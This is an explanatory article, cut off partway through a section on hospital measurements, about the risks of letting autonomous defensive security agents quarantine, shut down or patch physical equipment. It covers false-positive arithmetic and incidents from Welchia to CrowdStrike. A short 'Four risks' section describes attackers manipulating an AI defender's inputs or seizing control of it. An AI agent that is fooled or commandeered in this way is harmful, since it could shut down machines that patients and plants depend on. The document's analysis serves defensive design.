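# Giving autonomous defensive agents authority to disable or patch physical machines

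## What defensive agents can do to a machine, and how they go wrong

A defensive agent is software that detects an attack on a computer system, or a flaw that an attacker could use, and then chooses and carries out a response itself. Much security software only warns a person, who decides what to do. A defensive agent can disconnect a computer from its network, switch it off or replace its software, often within seconds. On an office laptop, a mistake interrupts somebody's work for an afternoon, but the same commands can also reach the computer inside a robot arm, an infusion pump or a chemical plant's controller, where a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment.

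The argument for giving software this authority is mainly about speed. A joint report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute makes this argument using the example of HermeticWiper, malicious software that Russia launched against Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed the code within hours and published signatures for recognising it, yet it was still disabling machines at least a month into the war. An agent that waits for a person to approve every step loses its speed advantage, so somebody has to authorise it in advance to take certain actions alone. Which actions to authorise depends on how badly each can go wrong and how easily someone can undo it.

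### From an alert to new firmware

An agent's possible responses can be roughly ranked from least to most drastic. The least drastic is to raise an alert and leave the machine alone, which leaves nothing to undo but takes up someone's attention. The next is to block traffic by dropping certain messages or refusing certain connections. Deleting the blocking rule restores the flow at once, but it doesn't recover messages lost in the meantime, and one of them may have been an order to close a valve.

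Quarantine cuts a device or program off from the rest of the system while leaving it in place. Reconnecting a device should be simple unless the quarantine also blocks the message that would release it, in which case someone has to go to the device in person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that industrial components are often remote and have no permanent staff. Shutting a machine down is more disruptive than quarantine, because many industrial systems cannot stop and restart without affecting production.

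The top two rungs, patching and reflashing, change the machine itself. A patch alters its software to remove a flaw, and undoing it requires a rollback, which works only if someone has kept the earlier version and the device will accept it. NIST warns that a patch can remove a vulnerability but create a greater risk to production or safety, for instance if a control program loses some of its functions. Reflashing a device overwrites its firmware, the built-in software it needs to start. If that goes wrong, the device may be unable to receive a correction, and a technician then has to repair it over a cable or replace it. A bad update can also reach many machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

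Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An agent that blocks a machine's network connection for ten minutes can easily lift the block, and the system will be logged as restored, but this does not make up for anything the machine failed to do during those ten minutes.

Security engineers draw their main distinction near the bottom of this ladder, between intrusion detection, which reports activity that looks hostile, and intrusion prevention, which blocks it automatically. A detector can work from a copy of the network traffic, so its errors need not affect the machine, but a prevention system has to sit in the path of the traffic. O'Reilly's *Why not intrusion prevention?*, an excerpt from the handbook *Industrial Cybersecurity*, advises keeping prevention out of the industrial part of a network altogether, because a false positive there would block a legitimate command.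 A plant that follows this advice has alarms but no automatic response, which is the gap that defensive agents are supposed to fill.

### Why "off" is safe for a saw and not for a ventilator

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of the caution about acting on these systems comes from the ways they differ from office computers, which NIST describes. Offices routinely reboot faulty machines and can tolerate a short outage, but in OT a reboot may be unacceptable, and operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. OT commonly lasts ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and often runs an operating system its maker no longer patches. Some control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds, so even a delay can do harm. Office security protects data first, while OT security puts human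 safety first and the physical process second, and NIST states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

Applying that rule requires knowing each machine's safe state, the condition in which it does least harm when normal operation stops. A bench saw's safe state is off, because cutting the power brings the blade to rest. A ventilator keeps someone alive, so switching it off would do the harm an attacker might intend. Its safe state is closer to ventilating the patient at the last settings a clinician chose and accepting no new commands from the network.

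Industrial machines can be just as hard to patch or disable safely. NIST describes a case at NASA in which a security patch to a component controlling a large engineering oven, and the accompanying reboot, made the oven stop running. A fire followed and destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so the fire went undiscovered for three and a half hours. At a German steel mill in 2014, attackers disrupted the control systems so badly that operators could not shut a blast furnace down properly, which caused massive damage. An agent that quarantines a furnace's controller could also take away the controls needed to stop the furnace safely.

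The safe state can also change from hour to hour. A ventilator in a storeroom is safe switched off. An infusion pump may be delivering fluids that can wait or a drug the patient needs without interruption, and an agent that sees only network traffic often can't tell which. NIST therefore asks for a focused risk assessment before anyone isolates an OT system under attack, since isolation may itself affect safety, and it includes doing nothing among the possible responses.

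### Four risks

The most familiar failure is the false positive, in which a defence classifies harmless activity as an attack. This wastes an analyst's time if the defence can only raise alerts, but if the defence can act, it stops a machine when there is no attacker.

In adversarial triggering, an attacker deliberately causes the defence to act against the system it protects by producing something the defence will mistake for an attack. The attacker doesn't need to control the defence and may never touch the machine it stops. Triggering is easier when the defence is sensitive and acts quickly. CSET notes that skilled attackers can manipulate an AI system's inputs to make it reach wrong decisions that they have chosen, and that a defensive agent might fall for a deception that would not fool any human.

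In defender compromise, the attacker goes further and takes control of the defence, or of the system that commands it. The attacker can then do whatever the owner authorised the agent to do, perhaps to every machine the agent looks after. Authority to reflash firmware is especially valuable to the attacker. When attackers cut the power to more than 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, they also corrupted the firmware of communication devices at the substations.

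Another problem is unclear accountability, where no one can establish who must answer for a harmful action. That might be the company that sold the agent, the hospital that switched on automatic response, the employee who set the agent's sensitivity or the maker of the device that failed. CSET expects disputes over both fault and how to assess the damage, but it adds that ordinary security products and human defence teams already raise similar problems, and it sees no need for immediate regulation. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) are more concerned. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, they argue that existing governance and accountability mechanisms mostly assume AI systems that run briefly and do not act on their own, and that an agent that plans and learns continuously is hard to audit.

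Some measures that reduce one risk increase another. An owner can reduce false positives by making the agent wait for more evidence, but this gives a real attacker more time. Putting every machine under one console makes it clearer who is in charge, but an intruder who captures that console can then control every machine.

### Automation, autonomy and authority

Vendors use "automated" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, and Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, objects to this from the standpoint of robotics. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot repeating one weld thousands of times. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons under uncertainty and adapts to situations its designers never programmed. Mayoral-Vilches proposes a scale from Level 0, no tools at all, to Level 5, full autonomy, and in mid-2025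 placed the most advanced security tools at Levels 3 and 4. One example is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, while their own security team checked its findings before submitting them. The worry is that a customer who believes the label will reduce supervision of a tool that still needs it. (Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics and helped build a competing tool, which does not make the point wrong.)

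For physical machines, it matters at least as much to distinguish autonomy, which is how a system reaches a decision, from authority, which is what it may do about it. A crude fixed rule that is allowed to cut the power can do more damage than a sophisticated agent that is only allowed to send messages.

In published research, defensive agents have much less authority than offensive ones, which search for weaknesses and exploit them. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and graded the systems by how far each may go without human approval. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, Level 1 systems assist a human operator, Level 2 systems carry out parts of a job but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from beginning to end with little or no human involvement. Of the 47 offensive systems, 39 (83.0%) reached Level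 3, compared with only 5 of the 35 defensive systems (14.3%). Of the other defensive systems, 10 were at Level 2, 15 at Level 1 and 5 at Level 0.

The survey also reports that 85.7% of defensive systems have some ability to execute actions, compared with all of the offensive ones. This overstates what the defensive systems can do, because Shahriar and colleagues did not measure execution separately. They counted every system at Level 1 or above, and Level 1 is a copilot. Only 15 of the 35 defensive systems (43%) are at levels where a system carries out even part of a workflow independently. Their example of a Level 3 defensive system handles threat intelligence, which means it reads and interprets reports about attackers. These are also research systems, so the numbers are weak evidence of what companies have installed.

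Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap more to choice than to ability. Offensive agents often work inside sandboxes, test environments where breaking things does no harm. Fully autonomous defensive response remains uncommon because quarantining a computer or disabling its connection can seriously disrupt operations. Only 6 papers in the survey dealt with response, compared with 27 on detection. According to CSET, human defenders also rarely have full authority to act without approval.

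Joint guidance from nine government agencies, led by those of the United States and Australia, supports the same conclusion for OT (NSA, 2025). *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Whether that person can intervene in time depends on how the system is designed.

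### Ten thousand false alarms

The strongest technical reason for holding back comes from arithmetic, and better software only partly removes it. Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, such as logins, connections and commands, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That sounds like a good detector. On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

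P(attack | alarm) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. An agent that shut down a machine at every alarm would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, in which people attend to a test's accuracy and forget how rare its target is. Axelsson (1999) applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson thought the security officer would soon stop checking them. The false-alarm rate therefore limits how useful the whole system can be. The same is true of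 the 10-million-event network, where raising detection from 99% to 100% adds only a tenth of an alarm a day, and making half the alarms genuine would take a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

Axelsson admitted that the probabilities behind these figures were assumptions. A test published the year before had seemed to show that detectors could reach low false-alarm rates, but Axelsson replied that their developers had trained them on data very like the test data. A fairer objection is to counting individual events, since ten thousand false alarms may come from a few dozen recurring causes that engineers can find and tune out. NIST recommends tuning OT sensors this way, by running them in a learning mode on the real network and setting their thresholds from a baseline of normal behaviour. Tuning can greatly reduce false alarms, but hostile events remain rare, so a detector needs an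 extremely low false-alarm rate before most of its alarms are real.

The other obvious remedy is to require a second detector to confirm an alarm before the agent acts. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, it confirms 9.8 of the 9.9 real alarms and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. About half of the confirmed alarms are then real. Adding a third such detector would reduce false alarms to one every hundred days, and 99.9% of the alarms confirmed by all three would be real.

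That calculation depends on the detectors being independent, which is its weakest assumption. A single cause can easily trigger false alarms in several detectors. When a vendor's engineer logs in remotely at night to repair a controller, this produces an unexpected login, a connection from an unfamiliar address and a configuration change. All three are on NIST's list of events worth watching, but here they are harmless. If just a tenth of the events that trigger false alarms in the first detector also do so in the second, 1,000 false alarms remain instead of 10, and the chance that an alarm confirmed by both is real falls from about 50% to 1%. An attacker who wants to provoke a shutdown can also try to trigger both detectors.

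A second indicator is therefore more useful when it comes from a source independent of the first. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that staff check AI outputs against alternative sources such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A thermometer on separate wiring will not raise a false alarm over a maintenance login, but it also will not detect an intrusion until the temperature is affected.

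### When to act

How certain an agent should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Write L_stop for the loss from a needless stop and L_attack for the loss from an unchecked attack, and let p be the probability that the attack is real. If the agent acts and there was no attack, it has caused L_stop, so acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_stop. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × L_attack. Provided that acting does stop the attack, the agent should act when

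p > L_stop / (L_stop + L_attack)

If needlessly stopping an office laptop has a loss of 1 and an unchecked attack has a loss of 9, the threshold is 0.1, so a fairly weak suspicion justifies cutting the laptop off. If the losses are reversed for a bedside device, the threshold is 0.9. These numbers are illustrative. Comparing the thresholds with the detectors above gives the following results.

| Evidence required | False alarms a day | Chance the alarm is real | Laptop (threshold 0.1) | Bedside device (threshold 0.9) |
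|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10,000 | 0.1% | Do not act | Do not act |
| Two, fully independent | 10 | about 50% | Act | Do not act |
| Two, sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 1,000 | 1% | Do not act | Do not act |
| Three, fully independent | 0.01 | 99.9% | Act | Act |

Even for the laptop, one good detector is not enough, and refusing ever to act doesn't solve the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, notes that responding to every signal is costly when few users are attackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, it proposes a waiting-time policy, which sets how long to wait before responding to a signal. This suits an attack that unfolds over days much better than one that finishes in seconds.

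Both losses are hard to estimate. L_stop can fall on people far from the machine. In May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carried more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day to the US East Coast, shut it down after ransomware struck its office systems. Two years later, NIST knew of no evidence that the ransomware had directly affected the pipeline's controls. People made the decision to shut down without a defensive agent, but they faced the same uncertainty. L_attack varies just as much. The figure of 1 used above might fit an intruder copying records from an infusion pump, but not one changing the dose. If L_attack rises to 90, the threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.09. The agent therefore has to judge what kind of attack it is seeing, which Axelsson acknowledged is left out when detection is treated as a yes-or-no question.

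The rule also rests on the generous assumption that a stop does no harm if the attack is real. That fails for a machine like a ventilator, because the patient loses the ventilator either way. If stopping does L_stop of harm in both cases, acting makes sense only when p exceeds L_stop / L_attack. For the laptop, this raises the threshold only from 0.10 to 0.11. For the bedside device, the threshold becomes 9, and since a probability can't exceed 1, no amount of evidence would justify the shutdown.

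The agent could act on weaker evidence if it took a milder action. Suppose it can block the device's network traffic while the device keeps treating the patient, and suppose the harm of a needless block is 0.25 instead of 9. The threshold then falls to 0.2, or 0.25 under the harsher version of the rule, and two truly independent indicators would be enough to justify the block.

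## Early incidents: scans, antivirus and a patching worm, 2003 to 2016

Those thresholds assume that an owner knows what a defensive action will do to a machine. Owners often don't, and the evidence predates defensive agents. In five incidents between 2003 and 2016, software or procedures meant to protect or maintain computers accidentally disrupted equipment ranging from a heart monitor to a nuclear reactor. None involved AI. The programs were simple and followed fixed instructions, so it is fairly easy to see where each one went wrong.

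### A worm that installed the patch

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many owners had not installed it. Somebody then released a second worm to remove Blaster. In *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, Bekker (2003) called this "a misguided attempt to do good."

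Security companies named the second worm Welchia or Nachi. It entered computers through the flaw that Blaster used or through an older one in Microsoft's web server software. It then deleted any copy of Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog for IT service companies, the worm was also programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004, so its author had evidently thought about limiting the harm.

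Most of the damage came from the way Welchia searched for new machines to infect. Every infected machine sent out pings, short messages that check whether a computer is present at a given address, and together these flooded the networks the machines shared. ITWeb published a warning from the antivirus company Symantec, which was receiving reports of severe disruption inside large companies, where some staff could not reach critical systems. Patrick Evans, Symantec's regional manager for Africa, complained that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, although Welchia's author had apparently meant it to do that job. According to a Smarter MSP blog post, the traffic also shut down the US Navy's unclassified network on 18 August, but the post was written years later and is weak evidence for this.

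Welchia also installed the patch improperly, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*, so an owner who found the patch on a machine could not assume it worked.

Welchia also reached industrial networks. *Cyber Incidents Involving Control Systems* (Turk, 2005) reviewed 120 incidents for the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In one of them, Welchia infected eight servers that helped control production at a petrochemical company in December 2003, four months after the worm's release. Staff had to disconnect the servers until they could remove the worm, and the company lost about five hours of production. Turk does not separate the time lost to the worm from the time lost to the disconnection.

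Welchia caused more disruption at a European utility that had not installed the patch. The system controlling the utility's electricity distribution shared routers with its office network. The worm flooded a router and cut off 30 to 40% of the traffic between the distribution system and the control centre. For the first 24 hours, staff thought they had a hardware fault. They could not monitor many substations from the control centre for three days, and the clean-up took about 40 person-weeks. The power stayed on, but Turk warns that an outage during those days could have had serious consequences. The utility did not disclose the incident, and was not required to, because no power was lost.

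Welchia's author was right that owners were too slow to patch, as Blaster had shown. But a worm's author doesn't know where it will end up, and so can't patch a plant the way its owner can, a few machines at a time, during a planned outage, after checking what each machine does. Even with legal permission to repair those servers, Welchia's author would not have known that a petrochemical plant depended on them.

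### The arm that was on standby

Welchia caused trouble through the volume of its traffic, but some industrial equipment fails under far less. A ping sweep sends a ping to each address on a network to list the connected devices. Security staff run sweeps routinely, and on an office network hardly anyone notices. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes what happened when people ran similar scans on industrial networks.

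One of those networks controlled nine-foot robotic arms. The controller of one arm was on standby when the sweep began, but during the sweep the arm became active and swung 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. Standby clearly wasn't a safe state if a stray message could set the arm moving, though whoever left the arm on standby may well have considered it one.

The second sweep was meant to inventory the devices on the network of a factory that made integrated circuits. A system that controlled production hung, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third case, a gas utility had hired consultants to test the security of its office network. They carelessly strayed into a part of the network directly connected to the control system, which locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

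Duggan gives no dates, places or company names, and does not explain what made the arm move. These are engineers' anecdotes that nobody can check against an investigation. The general explanation is still convincing. Industrial controllers stay in service so long that their processors are typically generations out of date, and a burst of traffic can easily overload them or the slow networks they use. A scanning tool also sends a much wider range of messages than ordinary use does, so it may trigger mistakes in the controllers' software that ordinary use never reveals.

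In a better-documented case of network traffic disrupting equipment, operators shut down Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in August 2006 after two water pumps failed. The pumps' controllers had locked up because of excess traffic on the plant's internal network. The Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste Sector Cyberdependencies* (2015) attributes the failure to a malfunction and rules out an attack, although later tests could not determine the source of the traffic.

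A defensive agent can therefore disrupt a physical machine just by gathering information. If it probes each device for flaws, it may stop one before choosing a response, even if that response is only to raise an alert. An agent that listens to a copy of the network traffic avoids this risk.

Duggan's alternatives put no test traffic on the working system. Staff can read the lists of connected devices that switches and routers already hold, follow the cables by hand, or listen passively to network traffic. If they need to scan for flaws, they can scan a duplicate or a test system. Duggan admits that this makes the job a little harder, and passive listening will also miss any device that is silent while staff are listening. Whatever the method, the operators should know that a test is under way, and if the process can be run manually, someone who can do that should be present.

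### An office update and a reactor

On 7 March 2008 an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the technology at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, installed a software update on a computer on the plant's business network. Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and that the update was designed to synchronise the data on the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well. Unit 2, which had been running at full power, shut down automatically and stayed down for 48 hours.

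Accounts differ on what the safety systems were reacting to. Krebs wrote that they shut down the reactor because they misread the missing data as a drop in the cooling water, and the Department of Homeland Security later gave much the same explanation.

The plant's own report on the day, included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real fall in the reactor's water level. The reactor lost its supply of feedwater, which replaces the water that boils away as steam, and shut down when the level in the vessel reached 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark. The level kept falling, to about 60 inches below zero, before two backup systems that had started automatically at 35 inches below zero restored it. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so roughly 90 inches of water still covered it at the lowest point. The flow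 from one backup system oscillated, so operators switched it to manual control, and it steadied.

The plant filed this report less than three hours after the shutdown, before anyone had established why the feedwater failed. The later accounts may therefore be more accurate about the cause, but the plant's report is better evidence about the water level because it gives measurements. The accounts may also be partly compatible, since the reset could have disturbed the equipment that supplies the water and made the level actually fall. If so, the shutdown was not a false positive, because the protection system responded correctly to a real danger that a software update had created.

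Krebs does not describe the update as a security patch, but a patch for the same computer might well have needed the same restart. An agent deciding whether to install it would probably have taken the computer for an ordinary office machine that was safe to reboot.

The company's spokeswoman, Carrie Phillips, told Krebs that its technicians had been looking for vulnerabilities and had already discovered that computers on the two networks were communicating in both directions. They had not yet fixed this. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it would synchronise the two systems, or that restarting one would reset the other. Plant engineers later physically removed the network connections between the affected servers. The Department of Homeland Security concluded that the operators had not fully understood how their devices depended on each other. That is fair, but the technicians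 did know about the two-way communication, and that knowledge had not reached the engineer.

The shutdown was expensive even though the safety systems worked. Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, told Krebs that an unplanned shutdown forces a utility to buy replacement power at about $1 million a day, or around $2 million for two days. Weiss was more concerned that each automatic shutdown relies on safety systems that might fail. He also expected that similar incidents had happened outside the nuclear industry, where companies do not have to disclose them. The European utility that kept quiet about Welchia suggests he is right. Because such incidents can go unreported, nobody can estimate from the known cases how often they happen.

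### A Windows file in quarantine

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a new signature file, the list of patterns its program used to recognise malicious software. One pattern mistakenly matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run many of its background services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the program identified this file as a virus and quarantined it.

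Without the file, computers shut down with an error and sometimes crashed, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Marcho (2010), also writing for Microsoft, warned that they would restart repeatedly. McAfee said the problem affected 0.5% of its corporate customers and a smaller share of home users, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. The article lists hospitals and police among those affected. The 0.5% is a share of customers, so a hospital with thousands of computers would count once.

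This false positive came from a single bad pattern, which made every vulnerable machine that received it commit the same error within a short time. Base rates don't explain it, because the false alarms in the earlier arithmetic were scattered among millions of harmless events. A low average rate of false alarms doesn't prevent many machines from making the same error at once.

Large organisations used a central tool, ePolicyOrchestrator, to distribute new signature files to all their computers. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a notice from a security-monitoring service, reported that the tool appeared to have spread the bad file faster. The tool could not undo the damage, because the affected machines lost their network connections. McAfee quickly supplied an additional file that suppressed the false detection, and after installing it a technician could restore svchost.exe from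 quarantine. This repair is easy on one computer, but if it takes fifteen minutes and somebody has to visit each machine, a hospital with 1,000 broken computers needs 250 hours of work.

The experts who spoke to eWEEK recommended controlling updates more carefully. An organisation can install each new signature file on a handful of computers and send it to the rest only if those keep running. This would have caught McAfee's error, because its effects appeared immediately. However, the remaining computers have no protection against new viruses until they receive the file.

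Range checks can similarly reject legitimate commands, as Turk's review shows. During a safety test at a European hydroelectric plant, operators tried to cut power quickly from about 70% to zero. The requested setting was outside a motor controller's accepted range, so the controller substituted a stored value. Some valves then acted to maintain the flow while others acted to reduce it, and the force of the water slammed them shut. The flow dropped by over 70% within a second. The plant was not damaged, but four others with the same control network closed for about two weeks.

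In April 2016 Merge Healthcare, an American maker of medical software, began recalling two products that store images of patients' eyes. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017) attributes the recall to the risk that an antivirus scan would mistake a newly captured image for an unwanted file and permanently delete it. McAfee's program had kept the file it quarantined, but a rollback cannot recover an image whose only copy has been deleted.

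### Five minutes without a heart monitor

Two months before that recall, antivirus software interrupted another of the company's products, Merge Hemo, during a heart procedure. Doctors use Merge Hemo in cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to diagnose heart disease. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software* (2017), which concerns a different fault, describes it as monitoring, measuring and recording the patient's physiological data. One part of the system collects the data through the catheters and sends it over a cable to a computer, where the doctors can see it, according to Softpedia's *Medical Equipment Crashes During Heart Procedure Because of Antivirus Scan*.

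On 8 February 2016 the antivirus program on that computer began a scan during a procedure, and the screen went black. Staff took about five minutes to restart the system. According to Healthcare Dive, the patient was sedated throughout and at risk from the delay. The doctors then finished the procedure, and *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the patient was not harmed.

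The antivirus program was running hourly scans, as someone had configured it to do, and had not mistaken anything for a virus. It was also checking every file, including patient data and medical images, which went against Merge's recommendations, according to HIPAA Journal. Hourly scans of every file would be a cautious choice on an office computer, but on this machine they competed with the software that was showing doctors the state of a patient's heart.

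The official explanation was customer error, but sources differ on who reached that conclusion. HIPAA Journal attributes the findings to an investigation by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, while Becker's Hospital Review describes an event report that the manufacturer filed with the FDA. The difference matters because a manufacturer has an interest in blaming the hospital's settings. The explanation may still be right, since the hospital apparently did ignore the recommendations. But a monitor that goes blank because another program is reading its files is also rather fragile, and a hospital might reasonably expect it to keep working.

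### Would anyone have said no?

Requiring a person's approval first, the usual remedy for harmful automatic action, would probably not have prevented most of these incidents, because somebody had already approved the action or very probably would have.

| Incident | Kind of failure | What people had approved | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | Repair without permission | Nothing | Leaving the patching to the owners |
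| Robot arm, wafers | Correct behaviour with an unforeseen physical effect | Probably the sweep | Passive listening, or a test system |
| Gas utility | The same, outside the agreed scope | A test of the office network | A barrier between the networks |
| Hatch | Correct behaviour with an unforeseen physical effect | The update | Review by someone who knew of the link |
| McAfee | Wrong classification | Automatic updates and quarantine | A trial on a few computers |
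| Merge Hemo | Use against the maker's instructions | Hourly scans of all files | Following the instructions, or no scans during procedures |

Requiring the owners' consent would have made the clearest difference in the Welchia case, because the petrochemical company could have refused or chosen a better time. But the requirement only restrains software whose author respects it, and someone who releases a worm has already decided not to ask. At the gas utility, the consultants also went beyond what they had permission to do. Having to ask again before entering the control system would probably have stopped them, if they had noticed where they were.

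An approver would most likely have allowed the two ping sweeps and the Hatch update, because taking an inventory of a network and updating an office computer both sound harmless. The Hatch update already involved a human decision, since an engineer chose to install it. Sending the request to the technicians who had found the link between the networks might have helped, but only if the request had mentioned that the update would synchronise data across that link.

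A prompt on each computer would have done little against McAfee's error. It would have named a file and a virus, as it does for a real infection. Most hospital staff have no reason to know that Windows depends on svchost.exe, so they would have relied on the same program that had made the mistake. Trying the update on a few computers first tests its effects without requiring anyone to recognise the file.

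The problem with Merge Hemo was timing. Whoever set up the hourly scans approved them in advance, when no patient was on the table. If the computer had prompted staff in the procedure room before starting the scan, they would surely have refused. But hourly prompts would be a nuisance, and sooner or later someone would press yes to clear the screen.

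## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The faulty file McAfee sent out in 2010 made its antivirus program remove part of Windows. On 19 July 2024 another American security company, CrowdStrike, sent out a file that crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run essential services, so the disruption was much wider than that percentage suggests. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some factories and ports briefly shut down. Eric Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, put the damage in the billions of dollars, and Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over its losses.

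### A security program in the kernel

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor monitors other programs for behavior typical of attacks and, if the customer's settings allow it, stops a program or blocks a file. It is a defensive agent in a modest sense, since it carries out some responses without human approval.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows keeps them separate from the kernel and from each other, so a web browser can crash while the rest of the computer keeps running. Code in the kernel has no such separation, so if it fails badly enough, the whole machine stops.

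Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies, including Microsoft, have accepted this risk. A driver, the usual form of added kernel software, can observe every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block either. It can load before malicious software that also tries to load early, and it may process heavy network traffic faster. It is also harder for an attacker with administrator rights to switch off. A driver is less resilient, however, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can.

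CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code only in new releases, but between releases it sends out detection rules in data files called channel files, so that customers can get protection against a new attack technique without waiting for new kernel code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fullest account of the failure, accurately describes these rules as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver." This offers little reassurance, because Microsoft's certification tests cover each sensor release with the channel files current at the time, and files written later reach the same kernel code without a new certification.

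### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and some attackers abuse. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor assembled a list of values describing the event, and a component called the Content Interpreter compared the list with the rules. This rule type defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

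The mismatch did no harm for about five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in the twenty-first field. The interpreter therefore never needed the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one with a non-wildcard pattern in that field.

The next time Windows reported a named pipe, the interpreter tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the contents as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid. In user mode this error would have crashed one program, but in the kernel it crashed the whole computer. Microsoft examined crash reports from affected machines and confirmed that the driver had read beyond its permitted memory.

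CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type, but all twelve automated test cases used a wildcard in the twenty-first field, and the stress test used a rule that matched any value. Another program, the Content Validator, checked each new file before release. It compared the July file with the definition, which also had 21 fields, and passed it. The interpreter had no check against reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike's preliminary review, in a copy archived by Publicnow (2024), nevertheless described the interpreter as designed to handle problematic content gracefully.

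CrowdStrike's layers of protection were not independent. The validator relied on a definition that contained an error, so it could not catch that error. Installing the finished file on a few ordinary Windows computers would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But the sensor stores channel files on disk, so a machine that had crashed still had its copy. When the machine restarted, the sensor read the same file and crashed Windows again the next time a named pipe was used. Because the sensor loads early to start before malicious software, the crash came before the computer could download a correction.

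According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. Tully and colleagues state that this required direct manual access to each computer and could not be done over the internet. At fifteen minutes a machine, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work.

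There were some shortcuts. CrowdStrike helped Microsoft develop a faster fix for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The American Hospital Association credited special updates from the two companies, as well as "manual restoration of millions of computers by hospitals", with speeding up recovery. (Millions in hospitals alone seems high, given a worldwide total of 8.5 million.)

CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, and that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 99% includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so the proportion of crashed machines that were working again could have been lower.

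### Measuring hospitals from the internet

The best measurements of what happened in hospitals come from Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks, so they had data for the two weeks before the outage and could continue for two weeks after it. All the hospitals belonged to organisations that used health-record software from Epic, a large American supplier.

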